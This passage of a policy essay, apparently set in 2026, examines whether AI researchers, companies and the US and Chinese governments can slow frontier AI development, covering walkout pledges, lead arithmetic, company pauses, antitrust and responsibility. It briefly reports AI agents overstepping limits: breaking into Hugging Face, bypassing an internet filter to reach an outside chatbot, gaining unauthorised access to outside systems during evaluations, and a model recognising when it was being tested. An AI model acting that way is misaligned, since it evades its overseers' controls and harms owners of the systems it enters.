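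- Chinese researchers might face government scrutiny as well as dismissal.
- Some people won't sign because they doubt that a walkout would help.

The author is encouraged by biologists who agreed not to pursue mirror life, organisms made from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things, because they could not rule out a catastrophe. The author grants that AI researchers and biologists differ in many ways. One difference is that AI researchers would be stopping their employers' main business.

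A commenter on the proposal suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers. The commenter also thought the less trustworthy labs were only two to five months behind the leaders, so a year-long pause would need the support of people at xAI. The author replied that companies still need their researchers but agreed that time may be running out for a walkout to have a major effect.

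Some of the July comments support that. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pre-training at Anthropic, wrote that AI models do more of his team's work every month. Alex Cloud, also at Anthropic, no longer writes code himself. If AI takes over most research, as many signatories fear, a company could keep operating through a walkout with a few loyal staff. Employees who want to use this form of power would therefore have to use it soon, probably before they have clear evidence that they need to.

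The author argues that a pledge would be useful even if nobody triggered it. A large total would show that researchers are willing to make a sacrifice, and a small one would be evidence against letting the industry regulate itself. The second claim is weak, because a small total could just as easily mean that researchers feared exposure or thought the scheme was hopeless as that they were not worried.

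### People who leave, people who stay and people who speak

Almost everything in this section comes from people who chose to speak, and they may feel differently about their power from those who kept quiet. People also choose whether to stay, which makes the evidence even harder to interpret.

Suppose 100 researchers join a company, and half feel able to make a difference while the other half feel powerless. If 10% of the first group and 40% of the second resign, 60% of the 75 who remain feel able to make a difference, and 80% of the 25 who left feel powerless. A journalist who interviewed only current staff would get a very different impression from one who interviewed only former staff, even though nobody had changed their mind.

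It could also work the other way round. The replaceability argument gives people who feel powerless a reason to stay, because if resigning changes nothing, staying does no harm and pays better. Coxon may have left because he thought he could achieve something by leaving, and his appeal to his former colleagues reads as if he believed they could too. Other people stay for reasons unrelated to control, such as a visa, a mortgage or enjoyment of the work.

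The July comments come from 70 of the 1,134 people on the first-day list, or about 6%, and Trask's figures suggest that only about 4% of staff at the three companies he counted had signed. People who think letters are useless are less likely to sign one, and even less likely to add a comment. The comments therefore probably overstate how many employees believe in joint action, and they may miss the most fatalistic employees entirely. Interviews have the same selection problem, sometimes at more than one stage. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, has published 12 of the 22 interviews it recorded for its project frominside.ai, so the published set leaves out ten interviews as well as every employee who was never recorded.

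A better test would be to ask a random sample of staff, with their names protected, how much they think they could change by staying, leaving or acting with colleagues. Surveys have covered how dangerous many AI researchers think AI is, but as the pledge's author points out, knowing that people are worried doesn't tell us when they would act. The survey proposed as a first step toward the pledge would cover when they would act, though only people willing to answer would take part.

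## How does rivalry between states change what insiders think they can control?

If employees walked out of every leading American lab, Alibaba and DeepSeek could keep working as before. Similarly, Congress can order American companies to slow down, but not Chinese ones. An insider who thinks companies and government could control the pace of AI in the US may therefore still doubt that anyone can control it worldwide.

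### Why countries find it harder to agree than companies do

When companies don't trust each other, their government can pass a law that binds them all, inspect their offices and fine any that break it. Nobody has that power over both the United States and China. Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said in September that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). But both countries can veto Security Council resolutions. President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

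Checking that a rival has kept its word is also harder between states. Outside evaluators like those Anthropic plans to admit would have to work inside Chinese companies, and Chinese inspectors inside American ones. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former US officials who favour talks partly because they would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. That prospect gives Beijing a reason to be wary of inspections. Companies also guard their secrets from each other, but they don't have to worry that a competitor will use them in a war.

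Company staff also have no part in the negotiations. The first round of US–China talks on AI took place within trade negotiations, led by US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Some executives have access to the leaders. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, attended the Trump–Xi summits in May and September, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). An engineer at OpenAI can hope to be heard only through public statements or unofficial meetings between the two countries' experts.

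### China as a reason not to slow down

On 8 September, the day Jacob Coxon announced his resignation, Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters", according to Axios. Taken literally, that remark matches the highest level of enmity in the 2013 race model, where each team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster and teams take the most risk. Trump also rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto.

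Amodei agrees with Bessent about the danger, but he sees some room to slow down, while Bessent's remark leaves none. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes Amodei as writing that AI projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would run risks that American companies are "carefully preventing". He adds that even if those projects avoided the risks, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concludes that democracies can slow down, but only by as much as American companies are ahead.

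Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei never defines a lead. One country might have the best model while the other has more AI in its factories, vehicles and hospitals, and a lead is dangerous only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter. He also warns that a large American lead could provoke a conflict. If Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might attack Taiwan or disrupt American AI development before the advantage became permanent.

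He finds it contradictory that Amodei fears AI will escape human control but expects Chinese AI to obey Beijing. This criticism is partly unfair, because Amodei considers both possibilities. Amodei's claim that American companies are carefully preventing the risks is harder to defend. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and Amodei admits in the same essay that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

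*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* raises a different objection, that authoritarian rule is internal to a country and doesn't make it a threat to others. Amodei could answer that any country able to dominate the rest militarily is dangerous. But that argument also applies to the United States, and China's leaders could use it to justify their own race.

The industry also helped to create the pressure it describes. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* links the Biden-era chip restrictions partly to a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. Companies profited as governments took an interest in AI. Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale, which supplies training data, received a $249 million deal from the Defense Department in 2022. Alexandr Wang, who founded Scale and is now Meta's chief AI officer,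 wrote in a 22 November essay that it is "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a vastly smarter superintelligence. Not all American politicians agree with Bessent. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared Wang's essay and called for a pause.

### How much time would a lead buy?

Amodei's limit is easier to assess with some arithmetic. Suppose American companies are *L* months ahead, and they cut their speed to a fraction *f* of what it was while Chinese companies carry on as before. The lead shrinks by 1 − *f* months every month, so it lasts

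*L* / (1 − *f*) months

If the Americans led China by six months and slowed to half speed, China would catch up in a year. The Americans would make six months' worth of progress in that year, which would give them six extra months for safety work. If they stopped completely, China would catch up in six months, and they would again gain six months. However they spread the slowdown, the time they can gain without falling behind equals their lead.

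This assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, but latecomers can learn from a leader's research. Let *k* be the share of an American slowdown that carries over to China. The time gained is then

*L* / (1 − *k*)

If rivals slow down half as much as American companies do, a six-month lead lets American companies delay development by a year before rivals catch up. But if AI is speeding up its own development, a six-month lead could soon mean a much larger difference in ability, and American companies would lose more by using up their lead.

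The size of *L* therefore matters a great deal, but the figures cited in this debate mostly measure computing resources instead. In *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, published in May, Anthropic wrote that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute, the processing power used to build and run AI. An analysis cited in The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* put the total processing capacity of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Bauschard reports estimates that the United States has more than ten times as many data centres as China, though the counts vary with how a data centre is defined.

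These numbers don't measure how far behind Chinese models are. Huawei's capacity doesn't even measure the computing power available to Chinese labs, which also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced compute would come from renting data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggling, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

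Anthropic accepts that Chinese labs remain close to the frontier despite having far fewer chips. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. But Alberto thinks China is too far behind for a slowdown to cost the West its lead. To apply Amodei's rule, we would need to know how many months it takes a Chinese model to match an American one on the same tests. That measure would still miss models that companies haven't released.

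Without an estimate of *L*, the length of the American lead, nobody can say how long a slowdown could last. But if the United States has any lead, the claim that any slowdown would hand it to China is too strong. Anthropic's six-week training delay would have threatened the American lead only if that lead was very short, and even then Anthropic's American rivals were free to continue.

Anthropic also believes that the United States can lengthen its lead. Testifying to the Senate for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to advanced chips and the tools for making them the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. So Anthropic treats China as a limit on how far American companies can slow down, but one that American policy can move. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* criticises the company for stating such beliefs more confidently than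 the facts support. Anthropic imagines two futures for 2028, one in which America has a commanding lead and one in which a neck-and-neck race ends in authoritarian leadership, but none in which both countries agree to hold back.

### What Beijing says

US efforts to extend its lead in AI may make an agreement with China less likely. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, which affects Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. On 1 December, China's Commerce Ministry said the United States was trying to suppress Chinese AI, Xiao reports in *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*.

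The state-run newspaper *Global Times* reacted similarly to Amodei's September essay, calling his proposal an attempt to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted by Alberto. State media have reasons to say this whatever Amodei proposes, but the complaint has some basis, because he wants American companies to slow down without losing their lead. An agreement that slowed both countries equally would keep China in second place.

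Chinese leaders have been more conciliatory. Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A government can want its AI to be controllable and still race to get it sooner.

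These are the views of officials and state media, not of the people who build AI in China. Developers at Alibaba or DeepSeek may feel they can't slow down because of American companies, just as some American insiders feel they can't because of China. They also depend on chips that the US government can withhold and answer to a government that can overrule them, so they may feel even less control than their American counterparts. Bessent treated all of these people as one actor with a settled intention when he said "the Chinese won't pause."

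### The talks since September

Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety when they met in Beijing in May. The first round took place in September, and during Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the governments announced a regular dialogue. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' official texts, which are almost identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The two sides agreed to exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

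The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country would be a likely reason for an alert. But he said both governments would first need to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on. By mid-November, neither had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

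Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to share their best practices for testing advanced models before release. Gilad Abiri, in the Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), wants them to go further by discussing what developers must do before releasing a system. That would come closer to pacing, because if both governments required the same tests, neither country's companies would fall behind by doing them.

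After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this, and that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

McGuire thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, is more hopeful. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, it reports that people involved in the talks had become more optimistic, and that the Chinese side blamed a lack of time for how little the September round settled. It suggests that the two countries should define what counts as a serious risk, set deadlines for reporting incidents and give other nations a larger voice.

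The governments scheduled the next round for 27 November. The proposed topics did not include a limit on the speed of AI development, so even a successful meeting would not have shown whether China would match an American slowdown. The talks could still make a later agreement easier, because governments that had agreed on what counts as losing control of a model could base limits on that definition.

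### What national security experts think the race is worth

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, asked current and former decision-makers and policymakers 70 questions about AI. The respondents included former under secretaries and retired senior officers. As people who work in national security, they might be expected to care most about staying ahead of China. The institute published the results in *Safety Takes a Back Seat* on 2 September 2026. The survey closed before that summer's incidents in which companies lost control of their models.

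According to the institute, 61% of respondents put the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. The survey defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 million people, which need not threaten human survival.

The 61% are the people who expect a risk of catastrophe equal to or greater than the most they would accept. Someone who expects a 3% risk and would accept 2% is included, but someone who expects 10% and would accept 20% is not. People can therefore be in the 61% without thinking catastrophe likely. Only 40% put the chance of a catastrophe by 2050 at 5% or more, so many of the 61% must have had low limits.

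Most of these experts think the danger of AI can outweigh the value of leading, which counts against Bessent's claim that nothing else matters if China pulls ahead. But the result doesn't mean that 61% want the United States to stop. Some may want the country to lead more carefully, and 72% ranked misuse of AI by adversaries among their top three concerns.

The institute's announcement gives no total number of respondents, and the invited experts may not represent the profession. The Future of Life Institute, which published a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, supported the work, though the Forecasting Research Institute was also a partner. Respondents doubted that norms and diplomacy would reduce the risk, but they were eager for measures to build trust between rival governments. Among 42 specialists in nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, 72% wanted such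 measures for AI, including sharing information about its use in systems that control nuclear weapons.

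## Could the companies slow down alone if they wanted to?

The US–China talks did not cover the speed of AI development, and Congress had passed no law on it, so any slowdown in 2026 had to come from the companies. Several of them held back some of their work that year without waiting for rivals to do the same.

### What they held back

An AI company can delay a model's training, its internal use or its release to customers. Delaying only the release protects the public from that model for a while, but the company's researchers can still use it to build the next one, so progress may not slow. Freedom Bunker reports that in late November, people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI said both companies had unreleased models far more capable than any on sale.

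| Company | What it held back | When | By early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of its Mythos model | February to June | A model of the same class went on sale on 9 June |
| OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Over |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted |
| Anthropic | External cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks, disclosed 31 August | New models released in September and November |
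| Meta | A Muse model | Disclosed by mid-September | Unclear |
| OpenAI | Other work with its most capable models | From late September | Newer models released by 19 November |
| OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | GPT-6.2 Astra released instead |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | November to January at least | Still on hold |
| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Announced 30 November | Still on hold |

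After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI first paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for doing well on practice tasks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company stopped this training for two weeks on models it was preparing to deploy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company also kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* calls the decision expensive and admirable. But OpenAI later released Astra even though, according to the same article, the people who tested it had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe, partly because the model recognised about half the time that it was in a test.

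On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI stopped that run and said it would also pause other training, testing and operation of its most capable models "with tool-use (defined broadly)". A week later Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), reported that the company had dropped GPT-6.1 Astra's October release because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope. By 19 November OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra, according to the blogger Zvi's newsletter *AI #195*. This suggests that the pause lasted no more than about eight weeks for at least some of the work.

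Anthropic disclosed its summer pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Freedom Bunker reports that the company later said in its share prospectus that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The November steps were different because, by Amodei's account, no incident prompted them. Besides delaying training, Anthropic is holding back general releases until its classifiers, the filters that detect misuse, improve. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, including several of its most senior capabilities leads.

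Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed its Muse AI launch over safety concerns, while implying that the industry as a whole didn't need to slow down (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). Meta's case is useful because the company also postponed a model, even though its chief executive doesn't complain of being trapped in a race.

### What restraint cost

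The pauses don't seem to have set OpenAI back much. According to Zvi, GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, and trailed it by three points on another index. OpenAI might have been ahead without the pauses.

Holding back Mythos was probably the act of restraint that set Anthropic back the most. In October, Amodei wrote that it had likely lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company. He made this estimate in defence of the company's record.

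It is too early to know how much the six-week delay will hurt Anthropic, because customers would not have seen the next model for months anyway. Google and OpenAI both released models in November, but they would presumably have done so without the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. But Tech Trenches points out that an index provider was adding the company to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy the shares, so the rise doesn't show how investors judged the delay.

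The delay was also small compared with the speed of Anthropic's research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic stopped only pre-training, but even if it had stopped all research for six weeks, the other 46 weeks at double speed would have produced about 1.8 times the old annual progress.

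Outsiders can't easily check even that the delay happened. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training begins. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether the company had just finished one round of pre-training and would have spent those weeks refining the results anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. The prospectus is better evidence, because a false statement there could have legal consequences. In it, Anthropic told investors on 26 October, before the essay, that it had delayed pre-training a new model by more than a month. The delay is probably real, but it is harder to establish how much it changed.

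### Safety promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety rules it sets for itself, had included a commitment never to train a model without guaranteeing adequate safety measures in advance. The company dropped that commitment in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026, nine months before the delay. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

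Frontier Voices' *Competition* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, telling *TIME* that the company didn't think it made sense to make "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Chris Painter of METR described the change as a move into "triage mode" and warned that danger could grow gradually without any single moment setting off alarms.

Kaplan's explanation is unusually direct evidence that race pressure changed a safety policy. Anthropic decided that it should no longer promise to pause, but Kaplan didn't claim that the company was unable to. Under the new rule, two companies level with each other would both be free to continue, although a pause might be most valuable in a close race. The leading team in *Racing to the Precipice* similarly takes only as much care as its lead allows.

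The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy already said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to cross a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own addition to the risk would be small in that case. OpenAI added a similar clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. 80,000 Hours sums up that clause as "If someone else cuts corners, we might have to as well", which is harsher than the original. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

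These clauses describe what the companies may do if rivals are careless. A company in an assurance game would also want to say what it would do if rivals were careful. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic did so in June by pledging to slow down if every rival did the same. The blog dismissed this as "a pledge that never has to be kept", since at least one rival would always refuse.

Anthropic chose the six-week delay unilaterally, though it had stopped promising to take such steps, which suggests that it had more room to hold back than Kaplan's explanation implied. But rivals can't plan around a discretionary delay as they can around a promise to pause at a known threshold, because they learn of the delay only when the company announces it and can't count on another.

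### What a company could do without an agreement

Steven Sinofsky's reply to the July letter, that the companies "could just stop", is true but doesn't address what would happen next. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs paced themselves, according to The Next Web. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, gave a more general defence of carrying on. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly, but only a 60% chance when another company does, Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

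Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks this compares racing with the wrong alternative. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes that a leading lab announce that it has stopped training frontier models, and perhaps also smaller-scale capabilities research. The lab would move staff to alignment and products instead of firing them, and would resume if nobody else paused. It could define the pause to suit its own teams, which is much easier than first negotiating a definition with every competitor. It could then work with others on a stricter version later.

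Dearnaley's figures help to explain why the option to resume matters. Let *r* be the chance that a pause persuades the others to join, and suppose, as an invented figure, that AI then has a 95% chance of going well. If the company stops for good, the chance of a good outcome is:

95*r* + 60 × (1 − *r*) = 60 + 35*r* per cent

This is better than 80% only if *r* is above about 57%. Now suppose that the company resumes if nobody joins, and that the lost time reduces the chance of a good outcome only from 80% to 78%. The result is:

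95*r* + 78 × (1 − *r*) = 78 + 17*r* per cent

Pausing is now better if *r* is above about 12%, so a leader who thinks rivals probably won't follow could still have good reason to pause. The result depends heavily on how much a failed pause hurts the leader. OpenAI paused some of its work twice and stayed near the front, which suggests that a pause of a few weeks may not hurt a company much.

Irving also argues that asking companies for a conditional pause isn't necessarily easier than asking for an unconditional one. A company that promises to stop if others do must decide whether the others really have stopped, and whether its promise was the reason. He doubts that companies usually act on evidence this ambiguous. His own proposal has the same difficulty when the company has to decide whether to resume.

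Anthropic's six-week delay is not the kind of pause he describes, because Amodei tied its length to Anthropic's own progress on security and alignment. The delay may make Anthropic's next model safer, but it gives OpenAI or Google little reason to stop too.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model in capabilities research is far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude, Anthropic's model, would lead to a system nobody could stop. Six waits of 14 days would delay that system by 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. The waits of 60 to 90 days that Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants in law would delay it by 360 to 540 days. Häggström thinks a company that may be about to destroy the world should take any chance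 of delay unconditionally. Amodei answers that the 14-day wait is an experiment that may grow longer, and that rivals are only months behind. Häggström's arithmetic alone doesn't establish his conclusion, because if the labs really are that close, a 60-day wait by Anthropic alone might lose it the lead without stopping a rival from building the same system.

### Does the law stop them?

The companies' fear of antitrust law applies only to some of these options. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, doesn't stop a company from delaying its own model, because the company has made no agreement with a competitor. Antitrust law also doesn't prevent it from admitting evaluators or adopting a longer waiting period. A joint limit on training is much riskier, because competitors would be agreeing to produce less. The legal risk of Irving's pause is somewhere in between, since a public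 offer to stop if rivals stop could look like an invitation to collude.

Altman has said that OpenAI doesn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to address safety, according to DT Next's *Slowdown feasibility*. Companies can ask the Justice Department how it would treat a planned agreement before they make it. A company that considers antitrust law its main obstacle should be willing to submit a specific proposal.

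The government has already brought the rivals together once. On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei welcomed it because it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. An auditor could help companies trust one another's claims, but the measures the Associated Press lists don't limit how fast anyone trains a model.

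Some state legislators think the companies can go further without waiting for Washington. On 3 September, the sponsors of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California called on the labs to jointly negotiate a pacing framework that outsiders can verify, and to set it up at once. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI will probably advance faster than governments can act. It doesn't discuss antitrust law, though, and state legislators can't exempt anyone from the federal statute.

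### The charge of self-interest

Alex Bores, one of those legislators, has also accused OpenAI of lobbying against the audits that would make restraint easier to trust. Anthropic has been open to a similar charge since October, when *Politico* reported on a draft bill the company was promoting in Congress. Under that draft, according to Tech Trenches, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The bill would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation. An Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would change that part, and Amodei's November essay supports letting states go further than federal law.

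Lobbying is useful evidence because a company can't blame its rivals for it. No competitor forces OpenAI to oppose an audit requirement that would apply to everyone. A company may have honest reasons to oppose a particular bill, such as bad drafting or conflicting state rules, but if it feels trapped in a race, it should usually want a rule that binds its competitors too.

Karpf makes the broader accusation that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company will revise them if they get in its way. The February policy change is a precedent for such a revision. But the proposed 60 to 90-day wait doesn't obviously favour a leader, because it would hurt a company more the further ahead it was. It might favour large companies over small ones, because a newly listed company that has raised $81 billion can afford testing that a start-up can't.

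Tech Trenches finds it suspicious that Anthropic's warnings keep appearing near product launches and fundraising. Claude Opus 5.5 came out 10 days after the September essay, and the November essay came out 11 days after the company's stock market debut. The blog admits that it can't prove anyone planned the timing. Anthropic also releases models and raises money so often that it would have trouble publishing anything far from one of these events.

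Freedom Bunker quotes Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product executive, as saying, "We called for pacing, not pausing". She is right that continuing to sell products is consistent with the company's position, but it is harder to argue that the race required Anthropic's share offering. OpenAI, which competes with Anthropic for customers and researchers, said it would hold off on going public in 2026 while it continued its safety work, according to DT Next. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons, but its decision suggests that a leading company can delay a share offering and stay in the race.

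### "If I don't, someone else will"

Much of the companies' defence relies on the replaceability argument, which the philosopher Jonathan Glover examined in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits it would be better if his country did no such research, but says someone else will do the job if he refuses. Glover pointed out that a hired assassin could say the same.

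Glover took the argument seriously because he cared about what difference an action makes. If refusing changes nothing, it is hard to object to the action by pointing to its results. But people often leave out some of the results, such as how one person's refusal or consent influences what others do next. Jacob Coxon may have been easy to replace, but millions of people saw his reasons for leaving.

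The argument that someone else would do the work anyway is weaker for a company than for an engineer, because a company can hire another engineer in weeks but nobody can instantly replace a leading lab. In Gan's model, when one of three equally capable labs nearly stopped its capabilities research, the other two also did less of it.

Glover also considered harms that are too small to notice individually. In his best-known example, 100 hungry bandits raid a village where 100 people each have a bowl of 100 beans. If each bandit steals one person's lunch, each has harmed someone. If instead each takes a single bean from every bowl, no villager would notice the loss of one bean, yet the villagers end up just as hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a share of the total harm, even though no one can detect what he individually contributed.

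Anthropic's 2024 clause about its small addition to the risk resembles the bandits' excuse. In the earlier two-lab example, one lab slowing down alone lowers the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, and both slowing down lowers it by 12. A lab might say it is responsible for 2 points, but if the labs share responsibility for the whole avoidable risk, as Glover's bandits do for the missing lunches, each is responsible for 6. Glover meant his principle for harms that add up gradually. Extinction either happens or doesn't, but its probability can rise gradually.

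Some insiders go beyond saying they are replaceable and argue that someone worse will build the technology if they don't. The blogger Scott Alexander defended a version of this argument in the autumn, when he criticized a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA). His first choice is a pause by everyone, and his second is a pause agreed among the companies that take alignment seriously. If neither happens, he wants the more careful companies to stay in the race. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes him comparing quitting to unilateral nuclear disarmament, or to asking Ukraine to surrender because war is evil.

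Pace answers with a different analogy. A government learns that drug cartels are arming to overthrow it, and that a second group is arming to overthrow it first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. He asks whether the government should reward the second group. The analogies differ on whether joining the race adds to the danger. Keeping nuclear weapons may deter an attack, but a second coup attempt is another threat to the government. An AI company that tries to get ahead reduces the danger if its lead lets it make AI safer, but adds to it if its own models could escape control.

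Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that letting careful companies race ahead is in practice the same as openly racing for dominance, because both start from the belief that one's own side is good. He worries that if everyone reasoned like Alexander, OpenAI, Anthropic and a Chinese lab could each believe it was the careful one, and together they would produce the race that each was trying to make safe. Zvi, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, fully rejects the excuse that someone else would do it anyway, but accepts Alexander's point that it makes sense to prepare for a world without a global pause.

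### Telling powerlessness from an excuse

Bandura studied how people do harm without feeling that they have broken their own moral standards. One way, which he called displacement of responsibility, is to see their actions as the result of someone else's orders. Another is diffusion of responsibility, in which people lose sight of their own part because many people share the work or the decision. In an experiment he published with two colleagues in 1975, participants chose the strength of electric shocks that they believed other people would receive. They chose stronger shocks when they thought the level would be the average of several people's choices than when they thought their choice alone would set it.

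Both ideas fit AI companies, though not perfectly. A chief executive who says that rivals or China leave him no choice is displacing responsibility, but no superior gave him an order. Diffusion fits employees better, because hundreds of people contribute to a model and several companies are building similar ones. An engineer could correctly believe that her own work adds almost nothing while the combined work of everyone like her adds a great deal.

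Asking the government for help can be displacement too, or it can be a sensible way to get something that no company can achieve alone, and the wording of the request doesn't show which. Ruxandra Teslo, a writer who discussed the industry with the *New York Times*, said some people in Silicon Valley "want to be stopped by an external force" but feel that they can't stop on their own (quoted in Zvi's *Being Against Handoverism*). She could be describing real powerlessness or a comfortable excuse to continue.

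The choices that rivals don't constrain offer some evidence. Someone who feels trapped by the race, for example, has little reason to resist audits that apply to every company. Both leading companies have mixed records. OpenAI postponed its share offering but, if Bores is right, fought mandatory audits. Anthropic went public but moved senior researchers away from the work that keeps it competitive, a reassignment that is hard to dismiss as public relations.

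Another way to tell is to watch what happens when an obstacle shrinks. By mid-September, Amodei, Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all publicly supported slowing down, so each had more reason than before to think the others might cooperate. Altman had also said that he didn't need to wait for an antitrust exemption. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all released new models in the following ten weeks. Leaders can declare support without acting on it, and they may have had good reason to distrust one another's declarations, but a sincere company would then be expected to work on making its claims easier to check. According to Zvi in *AI #197*, OpenAI took a step of this kind by publishing how the perplexity of its base models had changed over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and OpenAI suggested that companies could use it to track progress and help pace it.

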